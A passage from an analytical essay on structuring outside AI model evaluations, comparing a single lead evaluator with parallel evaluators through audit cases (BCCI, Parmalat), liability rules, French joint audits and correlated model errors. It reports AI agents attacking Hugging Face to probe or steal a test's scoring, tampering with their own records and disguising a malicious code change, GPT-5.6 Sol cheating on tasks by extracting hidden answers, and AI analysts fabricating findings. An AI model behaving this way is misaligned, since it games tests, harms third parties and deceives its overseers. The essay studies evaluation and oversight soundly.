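Neither set of rules makes the auditor responsible for the accounts. In the PCAOB's model report, the company's management is responsible for the accounts and the controls that keep them accurate, and the auditor is responsible for its opinion. Similarly, an AI developer should answer for the safety of its model and what it tells the evaluators, and the lead evaluator should answer for whether the evidence justified the lead's conclusion.

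### BCCI's two auditors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had no auditor for the whole group for most of its existence. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after discovering huge fraud. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the bank, describes a structure that BCCI created to avoid regulation.

Ernst & Whinney audited BCCI's holding company and its Luxembourg bank. Price Waterhouse audited the bank in the Cayman Islands, where a substantial part of the fraud took place. Neither firm had the right to audit the whole group, and neither objected to this division for more than a decade. BCCI's chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, explained that when two companies in a group deal with each other, someone who knows only one company's position may get "half a picture". The Senate subcommittee that investigated BCCI concluded that dividing the audit was a significant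 means of hiding the frauds in the early years.

The arrangement broke down after the Cayman bank reported losses of about $500 million in 1985, as much as BCCI's entire capital. BCCI blamed unauthorised trading by a junior officer, and Price Waterhouse accepted that explanation. Ernst & Whinney first heard of the problem in February 1986 and later told the British parliament that the news had shaken its confidence in one of BCCI's top executives. In May it threatened to resign unless it could audit the whole group and BCCI improved its management and records. It resigned after months of talks, and Price Waterhouse audited the whole group from 1987.

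If the split had been the only problem, the fraud should have come to light soon afterwards. But Price Waterhouse didn't take its findings to the Bank of England until spring 1990, and didn't write the report that led to the closure until June 1991. In the meantime it criticised poor records and doubtful loans but went on approving the accounts.

In 2006 a British disciplinary body fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, with £825,000 in costs, for the Cayman office's audits of 1987, 1988 and 1989, when the firm was BCCI's sole auditor, according to Accountancy Age's *BCCI* (2006). The firm had approved the accounts without reservation even though they didn't properly disclose BCCI's relationship with ICIC, another Cayman group that BCCI effectively controlled. The disciplinary body didn't question the audit staff's honesty. The firm's chairman said BCCI had deceived Price Waterhouse, and pointed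 out in a second Accountancy Age article that the ruling did not find that the firm should have judged the accounts untrue.

So BCCI is good evidence that someone should be in charge, but weaker evidence that putting one firm in charge is enough. Even the sole auditor, Price Waterhouse, was a network of separate national partnerships. Its US partnership said it had no knowledge of the group audit, and the Senate subcommittee found no evidence that the British partnership had told the US one about BCCI's problems. Today's international standard requires the group auditor to tell component auditors about connected companies that bear on their work, which is the kind of information the US partnership lacked.

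### Parmalat's two auditors

The Italian dairy company Parmalat had an auditor for the whole group when it collapsed in December 2003. Deloitte had taken over that role from Grant Thornton in 1999 because Italian law required Parmalat to change its main auditor. But Grant Thornton continued to audit some of the subsidiaries, including Bonlat, a Cayman company that supposedly had almost €4 billion in an account at Bank of America. The bank said that the account did not exist and that its confirmation letter was forged.

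Grant Thornton had the forged letter. Deloitte could see from the group accounts that Bonlat mattered a great deal, but it relied on Grant Thornton for evidence that the money existed. Deloitte later paid Parmalat $149 million to settle the company's claims, so the court in that lawsuit never ruled on how much blame each firm bore.

A lead evaluator should go beyond a specialist's summary when the overall conclusion depends heavily on one piece of evidence. Under the current international auditing standard, when a component auditor chooses its own tests in a high-risk area, the group auditor must judge whether those tests are appropriate. Likewise, if the whole case for an AI model's safety rests on a monitoring system, the lead should find out how the specialist established that the system was running, and perhaps ask for the logs.

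### Who pays when several are at fault

BCCI's liquidators sued both audit firms to recover money for its creditors. They sought $1.5 billion from Price Waterhouse and $1.8 billion from Ernst & Young, which by then included Ernst & Whinney, according to Accountancy Age's *E&Y answers claim*. The parties settled for $195 million, about 2% of an original claim of $11 billion. Accountancy Age's *Insolvency* gives the firms' shares as $95 million and $35 million, with the rest from BCCI's main shareholder, the government of Abu Dhabi. Liability Risk and Insurance's *BCCI payout* puts Ernst & Young's share at $30 million and adds that Abu Dhabi's payment effectively prevented the auditors from suing the government in turn.

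If the parties don't settle, the outcome can depend heavily on how the law divides the loss. Under *joint and several liability*, victims can recover the entire loss from any one party at fault, and that party can then ask the others to contribute. Under *proportionate liability*, each party owes only its own share.

Suppose a flawed model causes $100 million in losses, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault, evaluator A 20% and evaluator B 10%. Suppose also that under joint and several liability, the parties that can pay cover any unpaid share in proportion to their own fault. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

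| Who can pay | Rule | Developer pays | A pays | B pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Either rule | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| A and B only | Joint and several | 0 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| A and B only | Proportionate | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A in full, B up to $5 million | Joint and several | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| A in full, B up to $5 million | Proportionate | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

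If the developer can pay, the choice of rule doesn't change the final bill. If it is bankrupt, joint and several liability protects the victims at the evaluators' expense, and A could pay almost five times its own share. Proportionate liability would instead leave most of the loss with the victims.

Having a lead evaluator slightly changes the result under proportionate liability. If A has hired B and answers for B's work, A owes $30 million whether or not B can pay, so the victims in the last row receive $30 million instead of $25 million. They also need to sue only one evaluator and don't have to prove which of the two made the mistake.

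The law could also make the developer liable for the full $100 million and each evaluator liable only for its own share. The victims could then claim the whole loss from the company that built the model and earned money from it, and the developer couldn't reduce that claim by hiring more evaluators.

### What evaluators owe people outside the contract

None of this helps victims unless the evaluator owed them a duty of care. An evaluator normally has a contract with the developer, but not with the public or a hospital that uses the model.

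In the English case *Galoo Ltd v Bright Grahame Murray*, the court held that a financial auditor doesn't owe a duty to a lender just because the lender might foreseeably rely on the audited accounts. The auditor must know that a particular lender might rely on them without making its own inquiries, and must intend it to do so. Under this test, an evaluator that publishes a report for anyone to read would rarely owe its readers a duty. It might owe one to a hospital if it wrote the report for that hospital while the hospital was deciding whether to buy the model.

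The auditor's knowledge can also come from the circumstances. Mondaq's *Accountants' Liability Briefing* describes a dispute in which the Royal Bank of Scotland lent money to a company on condition that it supplied audited accounts. The judge thought it arguable that the auditors knew enough about the bank's reliance on those accounts to owe the bank a duty. Since then, British auditors have commonly added a paragraph to their reports denying responsibility to anyone except the company's shareholders.

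The BCCI litigation is a closer parallel to using two evaluators. In *Bank of Credit and Commerce International (Overseas) Ltd v Price Waterhouse*, a judge in 1997 struck out the claim that Ernst & Whinney owed a duty to the Cayman bank, which Price Waterhouse audited. A year later the Court of Appeal allowed the claim to proceed, because an auditor could owe a duty even to a bank with its own auditors. But the relevant factors included whether the bank had other advisers to rely on and whether the auditor had a chance to issue a disclaimer. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator might owe outsiders less if a second evaluator had examined the same model.

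These cases concern financial losses. Courts have generally been more willing to recognise a duty when carelessness leads to physical injury, which would matter if the harm came from a biological weapon. Even then, victims would have to show that the evaluator had been careless and that a better evaluation would have prevented the harm. The second would be hard to prove when the evaluator couldn't block the release.

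Lawsuits by outsiders therefore probably do little to hold AI evaluators accountable currently. Evaluators' contracts with developers are rarely public, so it is also hard to know what they owe the developers. Their reputation probably matters more.

Evaluators can limit their responsibility through the wording of their reports, but some limits are useful to readers. When METR stated that checking OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack was outside its scope, readers learned what the evidence didn't cover. A blanket warning against relying on a report gives them no information about the model. A lead evaluator needs to be free to state specific limits, as METR did, but if it excludes every difficult question, it no longer answers for the whole.

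### Objections to a single lead

If a single lead evaluator fails, the whole evaluation can fail. Ernst & Whinney had lost confidence in BCCI's management by 1986, when Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit. The Senate subcommittee also found that BCCI had lent money to two of Price Waterhouse's Caribbean partnerships, which created an appearance of impropriety. If the sole auditor is too trusting, or has something to lose by being suspicious, no other firm has the standing to object.

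Even an honest lead can keep real flaws out of the final report. Suppose a specialist finds 70% of the flaws in its subject, and the lead wrongly dismisses one in ten of its warnings. The final report then includes only 63% of the flaws, compared with 70% if the specialist had published alone. The obvious remedy is to let specialists publish their own findings and say where they disagree with the lead. The lead would still answer for the overall conclusion, but couldn't stop a warning from being published. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body to inspect audits, perhaps by having another auditor repeat one with the same access.

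Another objection is that a lead can't judge work it doesn't understand. This is a bigger problem for AI than for accounting, where the auditors of a parent company and its subsidiary have similar training. A lead that specialises in alignment may not notice that a biologist's tasks were too easy. It can check the biologist's qualifications and ask whether the tests matched the claim, but sometimes it will have to pay a second biologist to review the work. That brings back some of the cost of parallel evaluation, though only for the questions on which the overall conclusion depends.

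The most practical objection is financial. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have far less capital than developers or insurers, and that their liability could be out of proportion to their fees and their part in the harm. Auditors might reasonably refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an outside assessment is most valuable. In the table, A paid up to $95 million. Even a one-in-200 chance of such a bill has an expected cost of $475,000, about the whole fee for a basic audit. A catastrophe could cost far more than $100 million.

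Insurance paid the auditors' part of the BCCI settlement, but AI evaluators can't count on the same protection. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others offer separate cover for it. They think insurance is more plausible for the everyday use of AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An evaluator asked to vouch that a model lacks a catastrophic ability would face those development risks.

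They suggest a carefully limited *safe harbour*, a legal protection for evaluators who test in good faith and follow accepted practices. It could also protect an evaluator from a developer that sues over an unfavourable report. But they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit was meant to address. A cap on the evaluator's liability would avoid this if the developer remained liable for everything above the cap. For example, a lead evaluator that charges $500,000 might owe at most $5 million. That would still be a serious loss for a small nonprofit, but it would be easier to insure than $95 million.

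### The developer's board and internal auditors

A lead evaluator who answers to outsiders needs someone inside the company who is accountable to the lead. Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides one version of this arrangement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that sign the code must make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. The code does not specify who does the checking.

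Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team could check that the company's safety controls work and that staff follow the rules for approving a release. They found little evidence that outside assurance covered these matters or compliance with safety policies. Internal auditors may also see material that a developer would never give an outsider.

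This would help with the compliance question that OpenAI's assessors don't have to answer, but internal auditors still work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. A lead evaluator could start from the auditors' records and repeat a sample of their checks. If the board had restricted what the auditors could examine, the lead should report that too.

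### Which parts public bodies should audit

The objections about expertise and liability are weaker if no private evaluator is responsible for the most dangerous questions. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private evaluators under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of security and governance.

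They base this on nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, covering subjects from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks to third parties were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were expensive to verify. At nuclear power plants, for example, public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence themselves, although the companies' internal auditors help collect it.

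The comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the division was effective or establish cause and effect. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they used the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. The argument about sensitive information is still plausible for AI. A government institute with security clearances can handle details about pathogens that a developer would hesitate to give to a private company, and it doesn't need the developer's fees.

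A public body would need enough staff to do this. Stein and colleagues estimate that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing. They also describe a middle option, where the public body appoints private auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to do good work rather than please the developer. The public body could choose the lead evaluator this way, run the most dangerous tests itself and let the lead coordinate the rest.

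BCCI is also a warning about this arrangement. The Independent reported that Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry found the Bank of England had come to rely "to an excessive extent" on Price Waterhouse, even though the Bank could not delegate its duty to supervise banks. According to the government's summary of the inquiry in Hansard (1992), supervisors, auditors and shareholders had also communicated poorly. The Bank of England didn't grasp the scale of the fraud until it received Price Waterhouse's report in June 1991. A government institute that appoints a lead evaluator would therefore still need its own staff who could read the underlying evidence and tell when the lead was wrong.

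## Whether two AI evaluators find different things

The Bank of England relied directly on Price Waterhouse, but two AI evaluators can share an error without reading each other's reports. How much the second evaluator adds depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses, which nobody seems to have measured for AI evaluators. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from two reviews at OpenAI, joint model tests by government institutes, and experiments on programmers and language models.

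### What two evaluators may have in common

An evaluator usually sees the records that the developer hands over. If the developer gives two evaluators the same records and leaves out the worst incidents, both will think the model behaves better than it does. Limits on access can also cause both to miss the same thing. AISI and Apollo Research would probably both have missed an ability that takes two weeks to draw out, because they had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

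Evaluators also share software. METR built Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, on Inspect AI, a framework that AISI created. Sharing a framework saves work, and people are more likely to find a bug when many of them use the same code. But a bug that cut long tasks short would make models look weaker in every evaluation that uses the framework until someone found it.

The field is small, so evaluators also share people. Someone who moves from one evaluator to another brings assumptions about which dangers matter and where to look for them.

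Two evaluators may also need the same developer's goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and information. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also let companies withdraw without public mention before they had approved any of their information for publication, so readers can't tell whether any company did. METR stands by its conclusions, but a second evaluator that also wanted to be invited back would feel the same pressure.

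### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research took part in two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They worked as a single team in both, so neither organisation independently checked the other's work.

The first review concerned the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

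OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine. METR gives these as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. The team agreed to answer seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The team did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

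The report's account of its evidence is the most useful part for anyone thinking about shared errors. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team used a large collection of messages that the agents had sent one another. It searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found only three of the 15.

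OpenAI then searched more carefully for the same 15 messages and found six, so the team's search had missed at least three. A larger sample of around 300 messages suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity. After that, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. Some were also in the first set. The team estimated that it now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. The team substantially expanded and revised its report, partly because it had learned that agents had tampered with small parts of their own records.

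A second team working from the original 285 transcripts would have lacked the same 70% of the activity. If it had reached the same conclusions, outsiders might have taken the agreement as confirmation. The investigators discovered the problem by comparing two kinds of data, which a single evaluator can do if the developer provides both. For an investigation like this, a second source of data may be more useful than a second evaluator.

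OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say the report notes any other redactions that were important to their conclusions.

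There was one joint report. A post on Redwood's website by Greenblatt (2026) summarises its findings without offering a separate conclusion from Redwood. One of the investigators also wrote a personal reaction, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in which she states that it doesn't represent the views of her employer or the other investigators.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outside team's 91-page one. According to Fortune, OpenAI's report covers events from before the attack to the days after it, while the outside team concentrated on how the agents worked together. But OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, so findings that appear in both were not necessarily reached independently.

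The investigators differed most clearly on the agents' motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described a forensic analysis by Hugging Face, the victim, which had counted roughly 17,600 automated actions. The article gave the agents' goal as stealing the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood's team later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Much of the difference is probably because the team had read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see mostly what the agents did to its systems. Investigators with different evidence can correct mistakes that they would often miss if they all had the same evidence.

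### The three-week pilot review

The second review concerned the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and the work lasted from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI's employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

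They found flaws that OpenAI says it has since fixed in the safeguards it uses in production. METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Two from METR, and one from Redwood on contract to METR | One from METR and one from Redwood |
| Time | Six days on site | Three weeks |
| Published | 91-page report on 26 August | Broad summary on 22 October |
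| Kept private | A longer selection of quotations | A 61-page report for OpenAI |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the report states whether anything important is missing | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had |
| Conclusions | One, joint | One, joint |

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find flaws the developer has missed. We can learn little from it about the value of the second outsider, because METR's researcher might have found everything alone, or each of the two might have found half.

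A second evaluator could also check the unverified fixes. Without knowing how the first team found the flaws, a new team could examine the repaired system and look for the same flaws or similar ones. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while the researchers were examining the version from 21 July, so a later check would also cover parts they never saw.

### How many flaws did neither evaluator find?

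Separate lists of findings, unlike a joint report, would show which flaws both evaluators found and which only one found. Suppose evaluators A and B examine the same monitoring system without comparing notes. A finds ten flaws and B finds eight. Four flaws are on both lists, so together they have found 14.

B found four of the ten flaws on A's list, or 40%. If B finds 40% of flaws in general, its eight findings imply a total of 20, so about six remain that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many in a second catch already have marks.

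The estimate assumes that B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not A found it. In practice, both evaluators will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones, so B's 40% success rate on A's list overstates its success rate on the rest, and more than six flaws remain. Evaluators with opposite strengths would overlap too little, which would make the estimate too high. Even an imperfect estimate is much better than none, and it needs only two dated lists. When two people work as one team, readers learn that they found 14 flaws but cannot estimate how many they missed.

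Redwood has published its own judgement of one of OpenAI's safety analyses. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally*, by a Redwood researcher, mostly agreed with the analysis. Staff from both Redwood and OpenAI had contributed to the discussion behind the review. If METR had assessed the same analysis without taking part in that discussion, outsiders could have compared conclusions from two separate organisations.

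### Government institutes that test together

The international network of AI safety institutes has run several joint testing exercises. In the third, in 2025, teams tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, handled fraud poorly, or could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

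The institutes aimed to align their methods, so this exercise is not an ideal place to measure how often evaluators disagree. A common method makes results easier to compare. If three teams run the same test and get different scores, something about how they ran it must matter, such as the software around the model or the number of attempts. They can then fix the problem or at least report it.

But the more similar the teams' methods become, the weaker their agreement is as evidence about the model. If the test is too easy, all three teams will give the model a high score, and if its questions have leaked into the model's training data, all three will overestimate the model's ability. An exercise to catch each other's mistakes therefore needs the teams to use different methods, at least for the part under suspicion, while an exercise to standardise methods needs them to use the same ones.

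In a later exercise on data leakage, Singapore's and South Korea's institutes made a sensible compromise. They agreed on the scoring criteria and the main features of the software that lets the model act as an agent, but each built its own test environment, partly to see whether that would affect the results. With this design, a difference in results suggests that the environments caused it. Matching results are less likely to come from a quirk of either environment, but both institutes will still be wrong if the scoring criteria are wrong.

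When a developer's system card lists several outside evaluators, readers can compare results only where the evaluators examined the same claim. Even then, readers need to know which model version, tools and scoring rules each evaluator used.

### One evaluator, three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules can matter more than who runs the test. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

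GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR published the result under each of three rules for counting such attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
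|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | No reliable measurement in this range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although they come from the same runs. If evaluator A had used the first rule and evaluator B the third, outsiders would have seen a huge disagreement between two teams that had observed the same behavior. If both had used the first rule, outsiders would have been reassured to see them agree on about 11 hours.

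Repeating the test would not have helped much. If B had repeated METR's evaluation and scored it by METR's standard rule, the interval would have narrowed from 5–40 hours to roughly 6–28. This generously counts B's runs as entirely new data, so that doubling the data shrinks the margin of error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of two). That is a useful gain, but it would not have helped in choosing between 11 and 270 hours.

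Which of the two extreme scores is appropriate depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the worry is whether the model could do a researcher's job, finding the answer in a hidden file shouldn't count, since a real research problem has no such file. But cheating is part of the ability in question if the worry is whether the model could get past restrictions to reach a goal. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

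The choice could also determine whether a developer needs stronger safeguards. Suppose the developer's policy required them once a model could do tasks that take a person 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two.

METR thought the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats. A second evaluator that wrote its own instructions could have tested this, while a repeat of METR's runs would not. It might have found that a clearer warning stopped most of the cheating, which would have brought the three estimates closer together.

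METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A second evaluator could easily have used the same scores to settle the same doubt, and would then have repeated any mistake in them.

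OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A developer with that right over two evaluators could remove the same fact from both reports, which would mislead readers even though neither evaluator had made a mistake.

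### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence directly in the 1980s. *N-version programming* means having several teams write a program from the same specification, running all the versions at once and taking the majority's answer. The hope is that different programmers make different mistakes, so that two correct versions out of three will outvote the faulty one.

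In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version then went through one million automated tests. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the assumption that the versions failed independently.

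In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. They describe the individual versions as extremely reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Shared errors matter more, relative to the joint failure rate expected under independence, when programs are very reliable. Suppose each of two versions of a program fails on one in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million. By the formula for joint misses, a correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 100 in a million. For two evaluators that each miss 30% of flaws, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 9% to 11.1%. Multiplying miss rates therefore gives an estimate that is slightly too low for mediocre evaluators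 but far too low for very good ones.

In this example, the second version is still worth having because it cuts failures from 1,000 in a million to 100. A University of Washington lecture slide similarly suggests that additional versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing what they had done. They had also limited their conclusion to the particular program in the experiment, so it can't supply a value of ρ for other software, let alone for AI evaluators. But the experiment does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their errors independent. The programmers shared a specification, and some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone. Two evaluators that test the same threshold also share a specification,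 and if the threshold is badly defined, neither will discover this by testing the model carefully.

For decades the main practical objection to N-version programming was that it multiplied the cost of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models can write many versions cheaply. AI agents may likewise come to do much of a second evaluator's work for little money. Whether that helps depends on whether different language models make different mistakes.

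### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two AI evaluators often find the same things. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one public set of test results and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models picking at random from the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

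Two models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is based on the other's language model. More surprisingly, a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An evaluator who chooses a model from a different company to get an independent opinion could therefore receive nearly the same opinion twice.

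Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair are accurate. This is awkward for evaluators, who want to use the best models for difficult analysis. A slightly weaker model with different blind spots could be the better second reader, as could a slightly weaker evaluator.

Taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily correct errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors may not fully explain the gap, because the vote also gave weak models as much influence as the best one.

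At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. On about 14% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one. The vote had no way to identify which model was right, but people who see evaluators disagree can ask for the evidence behind the disagreement.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

These results matter for the Hugging Face investigation because GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. The investigators had little choice but to use an AI model, since they had about 1,300 transcripts and many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or perhaps 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

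METR says the AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators eventually caught these errors but expect they missed others. Some of the report's main numbers depend on this work. For instance, the estimate that roughly 700 agents joined the attack comes from a search in which GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts.

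Random errors of this kind are easier to deal with than a consistent bias, because a second run may not repeat them. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators worry that this made the agents' behaviour look more innocent than it was. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to private code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it said the first may have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was.

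So the second opinion was further from the investigators' own reading than the first. This is a single anecdote, but it is the sort of result to expect from closely related models, given Kim and colleagues' findings. GPT-5.6 Sol agents were also among those that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

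A second evaluator that gave the same transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol would probably inherit much of this bias, even if it had no ties to METR. Using another developer's model should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Multiple-choice errors are only a rough guide here, because misjudging an agent's motives over millions of tokens is a different kind of mistake from choosing the wrong answer to a legal question. Models might share such misjudgments more or less often than they share wrong answers.

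The safest way for a second evaluator to differ from the first would be to have people read a random sample of the passages behind the AI analysts' claims. If the analysts give a misleading account in 10% of cases, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those cases about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The readers would still have to recognise it, and the investigators found short passages hard to understand without a lot of context. Reading thirty cases might therefore take weeks, much longer than the six days METR and Redwood's team had at OpenAI.

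## Evidence from industries that require two auditors or ratings

Outside evaluation of AI models is too new to have a track record, but company auditing has a long one. France requires joint audits of listed companies, as Denmark did until 2005, and some Swedish companies hire a second firm by choice. Researchers who compared the results have mostly found that the second firm raises audit fees without making the accounts noticeably more reliable. How much this counts against using a second AI evaluator depends on what the second auditor did.

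### How a French joint audit works

According to *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a guide from the French audit regulator H3C, both firms begin by studying the whole company. Each judges where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and how large an error would have to be to matter. They then agree on one plan and divide the testing. One firm might check sales and stock while the other checks debts and foreign subsidiaries.

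Afterwards each firm reads the other's files and decides whether the evidence supports the other's conclusions, a step called *cross-review*. Together they talk to the company's management about the main problems, and they sign one opinion. If they can't agree, their report has to set out both views.

Under French law, both firms answer for their joint audit opinion, and an investor can claim the full loss from either, as under joint and several liability. Unless the audit report records a disagreement, the law presumes that both firms held the same opinion, so one firm can't escape a lawsuit by pointing out that the other did the testing. Disciplinary bodies still judge each firm's conduct separately.

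In a French joint audit, most parts of the accounts are tested by only one of the two firms, and the other reads about that work. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this from a "double audit", in which two firms each do all the work. Parallel evaluation is close to a double audit with two published reports, rather than a joint audit.

Parallel evaluation, in which two firms each test everything, could find many more errors than a joint audit, in which they divide the testing and review each other's files. Suppose each firm finds 70% of the errors in whatever it tests, and a reviewer who reads the file spots a tenth of the errors the tester missed. The joint audit would then find 73% of all errors. Parallel evaluation would find 91% if the two firms' misses were independent, and about 80% if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. A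 finding that joint audits bring no benefit would therefore be only weak evidence against parallel evaluation.

### Second auditors who did very little

A legal duty to hire two firms doesn't guarantee that two firms do the work. In the 1980s, large audit networks in France and Denmark tried to get around the rule, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite a 1993 report that found the two auditors belonged to the same network at about 20 of the 100 largest French companies. The French audit profession banned this that year.

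France later added rules on how to divide the work. H3C presumes that the division is balanced if neither firm has more than 60% of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one has more than 70%. Its inspectors also check whether each firm reviewed the other's files.

Denmark never set a minimum share of the work for each auditor. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, published by H3C's successor, H2A, describes the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and a summary, and signed. Such extreme cases were apparently not widespread, but one firm often did most of the work. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, cites data from 2002 in which one firm did at least 80% of the audit at half of the Danish companies.

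### How researchers measure the quality of an audit

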